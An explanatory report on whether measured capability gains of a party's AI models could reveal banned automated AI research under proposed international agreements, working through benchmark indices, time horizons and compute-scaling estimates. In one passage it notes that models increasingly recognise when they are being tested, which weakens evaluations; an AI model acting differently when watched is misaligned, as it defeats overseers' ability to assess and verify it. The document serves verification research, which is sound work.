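# Capability trajectories as indirect evidence of prohibited automated AI research

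## What would a capability trajectory be evidence of?

A capability trajectory is the measured capability of one party's successive AI models, plotted against time. Researchers who study how states could police an agreement on AI have suggested using it as indirect evidence of a violation. The agreements, so far only proposed, would ban or limit automated AI research, in which AI systems design, run and interpret the experiments that make AI systems more capable. Outsiders can hardly observe that work, but they can more easily observe the finished models, at least when a party releases them. The researchers therefore suggest checking whether the models improve faster than the party's known resources can explain.

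Suppose a country signs an agreement, declares 20,000 AI chips and 500 researchers, and promises to keep both numbers fixed and not to let AI systems do its research. Inspectors count the chips and staff and find the declaration accurate. Two years later, the country's models still match those of the fastest developers elsewhere, even though those developers now have several times as many chips as they started with. The country may have kept up by having AI systems do research around the clock in a declared data centre. It may also have had unusually good researchers, a new source of training data, or chips that the inspectors missed.

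A country's declared inputs are the chips and staff it reports, and the verifying party is the government or international body that checks the report. The baseline is the rate of progress expected from a party that keeps the rules. The unexplained gain is the measured improvement minus what the declared inputs and the baseline predict.

### Where improvements come from

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, as methods and data improve. A new method that halves the compute needed for a result helps a developer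 as much as doubling its compute would under the old method.

A simple way to combine the two is to multiply them:

E = C × A

Here C is training compute, A is the efficiency of current methods relative to those of some starting date, and E is the "effective" compute behind a model. In the invented country C stays constant, but if its researchers triple A every year (an illustrative rate), E grows ninefold in two years and the models improve without new chips.

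A grows through research, which until recently only people did. Automated research would be a further source of growth. The American policy institute IFP divides the ability that automated research requires into software engineering, which covers the code for experiments and training runs, and research taste, which is the choice of experiments worth trying. Neither leaves a distinct mark on the finished model, since an idea that halves the cost of training has the same effect whether it came from a person or a machine.

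Inspectors may need evidence from finished models partly because research takes so little equipment that it is hard to watch directly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate by Peter Barnett that developers could have found around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s (a standard Nvidia data-centre chip) or their equivalent. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. AI systems that do research make monitoring harder still, because anyone who holds them can copy them and they are much harder to detect than human researchers. Once such systems are good enough, a violator can replace rare human experts with compute.

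However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so a violator who wants to advance the frontier will eventually need more chips, and larger numbers of chips are easier to find. Scher also thinks that closely monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

### Proposals that would need such a check

The strictest proposal is the draft agreement that Scher and three co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, published in November 2025. It is meant to prevent the creation of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition with two sets of controls. The compute controls would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring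 for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The research controls would ban work that advances towards superintelligence or that would undermine verification. Scher and colleagues consider both sets necessary because, even with compute capped, better algorithms and data would keep making the models that developers can still train more capable.

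The forecasting group AI Futures Project published "Plan A" in July 2026. The plan lets AI development continue under a speed limit. The group's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the US and China strike a deal in 2029 and hold off superintelligence until 2040, and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the text, the two countries would track down an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, move them to data centres that both can audit, and then raise a ceiling on AI capabilities together and at the same rate. They would also directly limit each company's rate of algorithmic progress.

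Plan A allows automated research. In the project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, AI systems that do AI research run inside special monitored data centres, where almost all code and experiments are open to the public. A verifying party with that much access would have little need to infer anything from capability trajectories. It would need them more under a weaker version of the deal that kept the speed limit but not the openness.

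The third document is a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP notes in its analysis that "pace" could mean many things. IFP's version would set thresholds for the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks. Once a company exceeded a threshold, the rule would steer resources away from those activities and towards safety work or wider use of existing AI. IFP's version comes closest to a rule aimed at automation itself, though IFP adds that progress under it might still be much faster than today's.

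### The diplomatic position

As of December 2026, no binding international limit on AI research, automated or human, is in force. The closest thing to a negotiation is a dialogue between the US and China, which the two governments announced in September along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official texts. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions any limits.

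The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Such an exchange could be of some use here, because a capability trajectory consists of such test results. Afterwards, Bessent described the result as an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contains even that understanding. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third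 Summit* (2026) reported agreement on "minimum guardrails" but did not say what they were, so it is weak support for any claim that research limits are under discussion.

A treaty does not look close. President Trump said at the same summit that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results may already be near the limit of what the relationship allows. IFP still wants Washington to use the dialogue to draw up joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. That seems sensible if a crisis could change the politics faster than engineers could build the verification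 tools.

### Scher's catalogue entry

Scher, who also led the MIRI draft, includes this check in a list of 28 mechanisms for verifying restrictions on AI research, which range from whistleblower rewards to automated review of training code. Scher calls it "Evaluating AI models to detect unexplained capability gains", and third parties would carry it out by testing a developer's models. The MIRI agreement would constrain both compute and research to stop capabilities from improving, so an increase in capability would indicate progress in at least one of the two.

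Scher thinks the mechanism is useful where the verifying party has little visibility into how a developer builds its models, for instance because governments lack the political will to admit inspectors. The verifying party still needs access to the models themselves to test them, so the mechanism fails when development is entirely secret. It could work if the authorities received models before deployment. He therefore lists it among the measures for declared organisations, companies known to do work close to the prohibited kind, rather than among those for covert projects.

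Two gaps in current science limit what measured performance can show. Researchers have no strong basis for predicting how the inputs to AI development affect the resulting model's capabilities, and without a prediction it is hard to call a gain unexplained. They also lack evaluation methods that remain reliable when models can tell they are being tested, which models increasingly can. Scher concludes that measured performance cannot be definitive evidence and can only indicate a need for further investigation.

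He does not seem to rate it highly even in that role. He ranks the mechanisms within each group by informally weighing their costs and benefits, and this one comes eleventh out of twelve. The top-ranked measures, automated code review and resident auditors, observe the research directly. A verifying party that can get those should probably prefer them.

### Two kinds of ban

Scher wrote his entry with a general halt in mind, in which all frontier research and all growth in compute have to stop. The expected gain in capabilities is then close to zero, so almost any improvement in a party's best models is suspicious. The verifying party hardly needs a theory of how inputs become capabilities.

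Under the agreement, the capability trajectory would be almost flat, though some progress could continue. The MIRI draft allows training below 10^24 FLOP, so a developer could lawfully train new models with methods known when the agreement took effect, and some of these might outperform its older models. Some illegal research would also continue. Scher offers a speculative guess that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level. Some of the remaining research might be done by individuals acting without government direction.

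If the agreement bans only automated research, people may still do research themselves and publish results, and compute may grow as declared. Capabilities would then rise every year even if everyone complied, so the verifying party would have to estimate how fast they should rise without automated research.

In an invented example, a party's models gain 12 points in a year on a capability index, with a measurement error of about 2 points either way. Under a general halt, the expected gain is near zero, so nearly all of the 12 points need explaining. Under a ban on automated research alone, the verifying party might estimate that the declared staff and chips should yield between 6 and 14 points, so a gain of 12 would raise no alarm. A party whose staff would have gained 7 points unaided could use prohibited automation to double its rate of progress and still reach only 14, the top of that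 range.

The strength of the evidence depends on how much likelier an observed gain is if the party cheats than if it complies. Suppose the verifying party starts with a 10% suspicion of cheating. Under a halt, a gain that is ten times as likely if the party cheats raises that suspicion to about 53%. Under the narrower ban, a compliant party could have made much the same gain. If cheating makes the gain only 1.5 times as likely, the suspicion rises to about 14%, and few governments would accuse another on that basis.

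A normal capability trajectory would be poor evidence of compliance if automation does not speed up progress much. IFP notes that full automation of AI research might only keep capability growth on its current trend. A party could then break the ban completely and show no unexplained gain, provided that the verifying party had assumed the trend would continue without automation.

Plan A falls between the two kinds. Tom Davidson summarizes the deal in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* as pausing software progress from about 2030 while total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033. The verifying party could set expected algorithmic progress near zero, as under a halt, but it would first have to subtract the effect of the added compute from any capability gains it observed. A modest error in that step could hide a good deal of forbidden research, or suggest it where there was none. A contributor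 to the plan grants in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that a version that limited compute instead of algorithms would be easier to enforce.

The rule that interferes least with ordinary research is therefore the hardest to check from results. Engineers at AI companies also already write much of their code with AI systems, so negotiators must decide how much AI help a ban on automated research would allow. Wherever they set the limit, a trajectory cannot show whether a laboratory has exceeded it. It can show at most that progress was faster than expected.

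### Four steps from a measurement to a suspicion

Under either kind of ban the verifying party has to reason through the same four steps, and it can go wrong at each.

1. Measure the capability of the party's successive models. Different benchmarks give different pictures, and statisticians can combine many of them into a single index, which brings its own assumptions. A developer can also hold its best models back or make the released ones look weaker than they are.

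2. Predict from the declared inputs what that capability should have been. This takes an estimate of how compute and research staff turn into better models, and the estimate has to come from the record of past developers, some of whom already used AI in their research. To the extent that they did, the baseline includes some of the very thing the ban prohibits, and the prediction comes out too high.

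3. Find a gap between the two that is larger than the combined error of the measurement and the prediction. Developers release major models at irregular intervals, so a year of data may amount to a handful of points. One strong release can look like an acceleration. A real acceleration can pass for a lucky release until several more have followed.

4. Attribute the gap to automated research. Even a perfect measurement and a perfect prediction would establish only that some input or some source of progress is missing from the declaration. Undeclared chips would fit. So would distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which three US agencies in September 2026 accused six Chinese companies of practising on American models (China called the charge groundless, as The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported).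 An honest breakthrough by the declared staff would fit as well.

How much the fourth step matters depends on the type of agreement. Under a general halt, most of the rival explanations are also violations. Secret chips and forbidden human research, for example, break the MIRI agreement just as automated research does, so the verifying party can act on the gap without knowing its cause. Under a ban on automation alone, a human breakthrough is legal, and mistaking it for automated research would punish a party for work it was allowed to do. In the invented country, the inspectors would have to ask for the experiment logs to find the cause.

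## How is a party's capability measured over time?

Testers usually measure a model with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. A single benchmark is a poor way to track capability over several years, because it separates models only within a limited range of ability. At first it is too hard, and every model scores close to zero. Then the scores rise and spread out. Eventually the best models get almost everything right, and further progress hardly shows. Researchers then call the benchmark saturated. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

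Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, do not distinguish between very weak models or between very strong ones. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0%, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, although the second was much more capable than the first. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new flagship model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest group of problems. The next model's Tier 4 score will be about the same whether it is slightly or vastly better than Astra.

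### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A long series therefore needs several benchmarks, with harder ones taking over as the older ones saturate, and some way to convert between them. Ho and colleagues, three of whom work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the study, adapted a method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. They give every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, both on the same scale, and predict the score as

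score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives values for two benchmarks of equal difficulty (D = 145.4) and different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. Take a model with a capability of 150. On ARC-AGI, C − D is 4.6, multiplying by 0.21 gives 0.966, and σ(0.966) is 0.72, so the model should score 72%. The same calculation for other capabilities and for WeirdML gives:

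| Capability | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Expected score on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 4% | 23% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 160 | 96% | 76% |
| 170 | 99% | 88% |

A capability increase from 150 to 160 points adds 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI, but an increase from 160 to 170 adds almost nothing. WeirdML remains informative for longer but is worse at distinguishing models of similar ability.

A verifying party would know the scores and have to estimate the other numbers from them. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks by searching for the values whose predicted scores came closest to 1,324 actual ones. Those scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but overlap makes up for many of the gaps. If an old model and a newer one both have scores on benchmark X, and the newer one and the newest both have scores on benchmark Y, the fit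 can place the oldest and the newest on one scale even though they share no benchmark. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary (adding the same amount to every C and D changes no prediction), so the researchers set both by convention.

The fit uses no release dates or training compute figures. This makes it suitable for checking an agreement, because the verifying party wants to compare capability with declared compute, and the comparison would be circular if the measure already assumed a relation between the two.

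### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a public version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* listed 59 benchmarks and 264 models in September 2026. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' reports for the other 14, which are mostly old. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

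The stated uncertainty matters to an accuser as much as the score. In the original paper, the error bars showed how far one could move a model's capability before the fit became 5% worse, a range that does not correspond to any particular probability. The ECI later came with 90% intervals, and on 4 November 2026 Epoch moved the index to a Bayesian model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* cites better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models as the reasons for the change.

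The Bayesian version starts from a very wide range of possible values for each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. It then draws thousands of complete sets of values, favouring those that fit the scores well. A model's ECI is its average capability across all the sets, and the stated interval covers the middle 90% of its capability values. The method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier ones less weight. Epoch AI now requires a model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, since scores near either end carry little information.

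For an accuser, the main benefit is probably being able to compare two models directly. Each set contains values for all the models, so the verifying party could calculate the share of sets in which a party's new model beats its old one by more than the predicted gain. It could not get that share from two separate intervals, because the errors in the two scores may be related. However, the new intervals are not necessarily narrower than the old ones, and they cover only the uncertainty that remains if the statistical model's assumptions hold. They do not account for badly chosen benchmarks or for a developer having trained on the answers.

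The two reference models' scores have no uncertainty because Epoch AI fixes them by definition. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two, and the newest models now score far from both. In the intervals that Epoch AI published before the change, GPT-5.1, which scored almost the same as GPT-5, had a range of 2.3 points. Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5, had a range of 6.4 points (159.3 to 165.8), equal to five to six months of progress at the recent rate. The newest models, which matter most to an accuser, are therefore among the frontier models with the least certain scores.

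Epoch fits all the data together, so adding new models and results may also shift the scores of models whose own results have not changed. The shifts are usually slight, but an agreement would have to specify which edition of the index counts. Otherwise, an accused party could reasonably object that its past scores had changed since it signed.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

An index score means nothing on its own, so it is awkward to explain to a diplomat. The main alternative is the time horizon, developed by the research organisation METR. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of mostly software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two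 hours.

Like any other benchmark, METR's tasks can become too easy for the models being tested. Locating the crossing point requires enough tasks that are too long for the model. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the crossing point lies beyond them, and its estimated position depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on a few results. METR warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Above that level, a doubling could be hard to distinguish from a quadrupling. The verifying party would need new tasks that take people days or weeks, and people would have to do them first to establish the times.

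Even below the ceiling, the horizons may not show whether progress is speeding up. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis with data up to GPT-5.2, fitted four growth curves to METR's results. All four fitted equally well but gave quite different forecasts. The horizon reaches 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 if the trend is a straight line, and between July 2028 and March 2032 if it bends upwards. An accuser would need better data to show that a party's progress has bent upwards.

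The index and the time horizon do agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from estimated capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both and keeping the rest for checking. The R² was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to try the same thing, the median was 0.62. On the paper's original scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, the relation is

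time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This relation gives a predicted horizon of just under four minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5. Because the relation is exponential, an error of only 0.1 in C changes the predicted horizon by about 45%.

There is some reason to be wary of counting the agreement between METR's time horizons and the ECI as independent confirmation. The time horizons are now one of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI, so part of the agreement is built in. Both measures also draw heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, so they could be wrong in the same way.

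### Errors in the tests

A constant error matters little to an accuser, because if every one of a party's models scores 5 points too high, the measured gain from one model to the next is unchanged. Errors that differ between successive models distort that gain, and they can arise even when the party wants its models to do well.

The choice of benchmarks can make a party's progress look faster or slower. Ho and colleagues think their own set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. That would make progress look faster for a party that turns its attention to mathematics and slower for one that improves at running long office projects. The weights are also partly accidental, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence. Developers can report only their flattering results, and their progress will look faster if they become more selective over time.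 Epoch limits this by running tests itself and using leaderboards that publish results regardless of outcome.

Models that score high on the chosen tests may not do as well at real work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it sets for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on the ECI.

A related problem is that a general index combines many skills into one number. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI in September, but 170 on the mathematics version and 164 on the software engineering version. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower than Astra on the general index (164) but higher on software engineering (167). If a party's models improve mainly at the engineering that automated research needs, a general index understates their progress in that area. It also overstates the overall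 progress of a party that specialises in heavily tested skills. The verifying party should probably follow the separate indices too, although they are noisier because each rests on fewer benchmarks.

Contamination, where a model's training data contain the test questions or close copies of them, can make a party's progress look faster than it is. So can tuning a model to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index overestimates some models because of such tuning, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune more aggressively. Tuning distorts the measured rate of progress when a developer starts or increases it. If the developer always tuned to the same degree, the error would largely cancel out. An innocent developer has commercial reasons to tune, while a violator who fears detection has reasons not to, so this error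 tends to produce false accusations. Inspectors could reduce it by writing their own test questions and keeping them secret.

Faulty test items usually make a party's progress look slower because they cap the score. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath's Tier 4 at 40%. If no correct solution can earn the marks for those problems, a perfect model scores 60%, and a party approaching that level appears to stall. Epoch therefore rescales the old scores, so that 48% becomes 80%. Without such a correction, replacing the faulty test with a sound one would make the first model to take the new version appear to have improved sharply. When Epoch corrected the whole benchmark, scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a page on a news aggregator. This suggests that the faults affected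 most models similarly.

### Errors in how the tests are run

Many tests run a model through software, often called a harness or scaffold, that gives it the task, runs its commands and manages the information it keeps between steps. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

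ARC-AGI-3 was not among the 59 benchmarks in the September list. But on a test with the slope of ARC-AGI, those two scores would correspond to capabilities about 30 points apart, or two years of progress at the recent rate. In a real fit, the other benchmarks would shrink this gap, and a score so close to 100% gives an imprecise estimate of a model's capability. Still, the same model could look ordinary or astonishing depending on which score was used.

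A party's progress looks faster than its models justify if its later models are tested with better supporting software than its earlier ones were. MindStudio, a vendor of AI tools, makes this complaint about OpenAI's launch chart, which compared the 99.9% result with those of older models run under less favourable conditions. Testing every model with the same basic software removes this bias, but it can make progress look slower than it is if the newer models are built to work with software that the test leaves out. The verifying party could test old and new models with both the basic and the newer software, if the agreement requires developers to keep old models available.

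The amount of computation used for each answer has a similar effect. Many current models can reason for longer before they reply, and their scores tend to rise when they do. The ECI takes the best score across a model's settings. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more computation for each answer. In Epoch AI's table, the Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 score between 1.8 and 3.0 points above the ordinary ones, equal to roughly six to eleven weeks of progress at the recent rate, though the intervals overlap. A party that uses more computation per answer with each new model will therefore appear to improve faster, even if the underlying models have hardly improved.

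Best scores can also hide progress because they don't reflect how much computation a model uses. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 75 minutes. A chart of best scores would show the gain of about 7 percentage points but not the drop in time. Time is only a rough guide to computation, but a party that greatly reduced the computation its models need, without raising their best scores, would seem to be progressing more slowly than it is. Inspectors would need to test each model at several fixed computation budgets to see both kinds of improvement.

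## How much progress would declared compute and staff explain?

To predict how much a party's models should improve, the verifying party could start from a formula with which Ho and colleagues relate a model's capability score to its training compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the capability score, F is the training compute in FLOP, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. The slope k is the gain in capability from a 2.7-fold increase in compute, which raises ln(F) by 1. Because of the logarithm, doubling the compute adds the same amount of capability at any scale. A method that makes training n times as efficient raises b by k × ln(n), the same gain as from n times the compute.

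For two successive models with training compute F₁ and F₂, the formula gives

expected gain = k × ln(F₂ / F₁) + normal rise in b

unexplained gain = measured gain − expected gain

The party under suspicion declares F₁ and F₂, while k and the normal rise in b come from the record of other developers.

### Finding k and the normal rise in b

One way to estimate k is to plot capability against ln(F) for every model with known training compute and measure the slope. Ho and colleagues get 0.22 this way, but they expect it to be too high. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope includes some of the gains from better methods.

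They therefore based their main estimate on families of models that a developer trained at different sizes with the same methods and data. Within such a family b is constant, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta and with four models each. The slopes were 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, averaging 0.168.

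Once k is known, b for any model is C − k × ln(F). Among models at the capability frontier, b rose by 0.297 units a year. This estimate excludes distilled models, because a distilled model also benefits from the compute used to train its teacher, which its own F does not include.

Twelve models from one company are weak evidence for a constant that might be used to support an accusation. Ho and colleagues could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 had such a low slope, and they trust it less than the other two. One unit on the original scale is about 24 ECI points, so a slope of 0.168 corresponds to about 4 ECI points for each rise of 1 in ln(F). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a much higher value of 6.5 points. A doubling of compute would then explain 2.8 points under the lower estimate and 4.5 under the higher one.

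### A worked example

Suppose a party declares that its training compute doubled in a year, and its best model gains 0.55 units over the previous year's. That was the average yearly gain at the frontier in the data of Ho and colleagues. With their central values:

- The extra compute explains 0.168 × ln(2) = 0.116 units.
- The normal rise in b explains 0.297 units.
- The expected gain is therefore 0.41 units, and the unexplained gain is 0.14.

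Dividing the gap by k and taking the exponential converts it into a compute ratio, exp(0.137 / 0.168) ≈ 2.3. The party's new model performs as if it had about 2.3 times the declared compute.

If the party had declared a fivefold rise in compute, the expected gain would have been 0.168 × ln(5) + 0.297 = 0.57 units, and there would have been nothing to explain. Such a rise would not have been unusual, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The party's progress is therefore ordinary, and it looks suspicious only because the party kept up with the frontier on less compute.

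The gap, about 3 ECI points, is also small compared with the measurement error. The published 90% intervals for recent frontier models were about 2 to 6 points wide. A verifying party would do better to wait, because if the same rates continued for a second year, the gap would double to 0.27 units, while the measurement error would probably not double.

The choice of model family matters about as much. The table repeats the example with each family's slope and the rise in b that Ho and colleagues calculated from that slope.

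| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Expected gain | Unexplained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

A lower k attributes less of past progress to compute and more to b. The two changes partly cancel out, but the unexplained gain still halves if the verifying party relies on LLaMA 3.1 alone. Its lawyers would have to defend that choice, and published estimates of algorithmic progress differ by far more than these three do.

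A chip count would not be enough to apply the formula, because F covers only the compute that went into the model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A developer in that position could double F without buying more chips by raising that share to 20%. The agreement would therefore have to require declarations for each training run.

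### What the normal rise in b assumes

The figure of 0.297 applies to developers who were expanding quickly. It may be too high for a party that has agreed to limit its inputs, and using too high a baseline would hide violations.

Some improvements work better at larger scale. Epoch AI discusses experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If much of the measured rise in b came from running a few such designs at ever larger scale, a party with constant compute should expect a smaller rise. The formula does not account for this, because it assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below the size of a frontier training run.

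Epoch AI also thinks that better data, much of it now produced by other models, accounts for a large part of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Developers spend billions of dollars on data, and a declaration of chips and staff would not include it.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that total research effort has tripled every year, as has algorithmic efficiency. To measure growth in effort, they average the growth in researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that help with research, weighting each by its share of spending. If effort and efficiency keep growing in proportion, a party whose research effort grows more slowly should eventually see b rise more slowly as well.

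Suppose the party in the example froze its staff, doubled its compute for experiments, and spends a third of its research budget on staff and the rest on experiments (invented shares). Its effort then grows by two-thirds of ln(2), or 0.46 a year, which is 42% of a frontier developer's ln(3), or 1.10. In the long run, its normal rise in b would be 42% of 0.297, or 0.125 units. The expected gain falls to 0.24 units and the unexplained gain rises to 0.31, more than twice the original answer. The correction should be smaller in the first year or two, since the party still has all the researchers it started with.

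### Can extra labour replace experiments?

That average works for inputs that grow at roughly similar rates. Automated research could multiply the labour while the number of chips stays the same, and the effect on progress then depends on how well labour can stand in for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat research as a form of production:

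dA/dt = θ × A^φ × R(K, L)^λ

A is the efficiency of current methods and dA/dt is its rate of improvement. K is the compute available for research, L is the labour of people or AI systems, and R is the research effort that the two produce together. The constant θ sets overall productivity. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1, and a lower value means researchers working in parallel duplicate more of each other's work.

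The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how K and L combine in R. When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising developer raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and researchers can make up for a lack of chips by designing and choosing their experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon have to wait for chips. If σ is 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, and extra labour alone achieves nothing.

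Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each firm's research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute, and found σ = 2.58. They then assumed that researchers have to test ideas on models close to the size of the largest ones. For this version, they replaced research compute with the number of such experiments a firm could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. The estimate fell to −0.10. In theory, σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

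The two versions interpret the same spending history differently. One uses the price of a single arithmetic operation, which fell sharply relative to wages while the firms spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. Buyers shift spending this way when the cheaper item is a good substitute for what they bought before. The other version uses the price of an experiment of near-frontier size, which rose relative to wages because training runs grew so fast. In that version, the firms spent a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

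### What automation could add when compute is fixed

The difference between the two estimates matters a great deal to a verifying party. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for R. If compute and labour have equal weight (an assumption made here for illustration) and both start at 1, it becomes

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows how much research effort rises when AI systems multiply labour and K stays at 1. The rows for 1 and 0 use the limits of the formula, because it is undefined there.

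| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (estimate using raw compute) | 4.6 | 35 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 (close to the estimate using frontier experiments) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If λ is 1, b at first rises in proportion to effort. A party with constant training compute would normally gain 0.297 units a year. With ten times the labour, it would gain about 1.4 units if σ is 2.58. That is more than twice the general frontier rate, and few measurement errors could hide it. If σ is 0.5, the same increase in labour would raise the gain to 0.54 units, about what an ordinary frontier developer gains. If σ is 0, the party would still gain 0.297 units, so the violation would leave no trace because the extra labour would not have sped up progress.

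These figures assume that the extra labour uses no compute, but automated researchers need chips to run. If they took up half of the party's research compute, ten times the labour would still raise effort 4.1-fold with σ at 2.58, but with σ at 0.5, effort would fall by about 5%. In the second case, the party would have little reason to break the ban unless it also had undeclared chips.

Tasks that only people can do could also limit the gain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many interdependent tasks, so the ones AI systems cannot yet do slow the rest.

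It is hard to say which estimate of σ is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu think the raw-compute version has better data. But if that version were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, yet the result changed completely. The higher estimate is also not very stable. It drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently. A value of 0.89 would make compute and labour weak complements.

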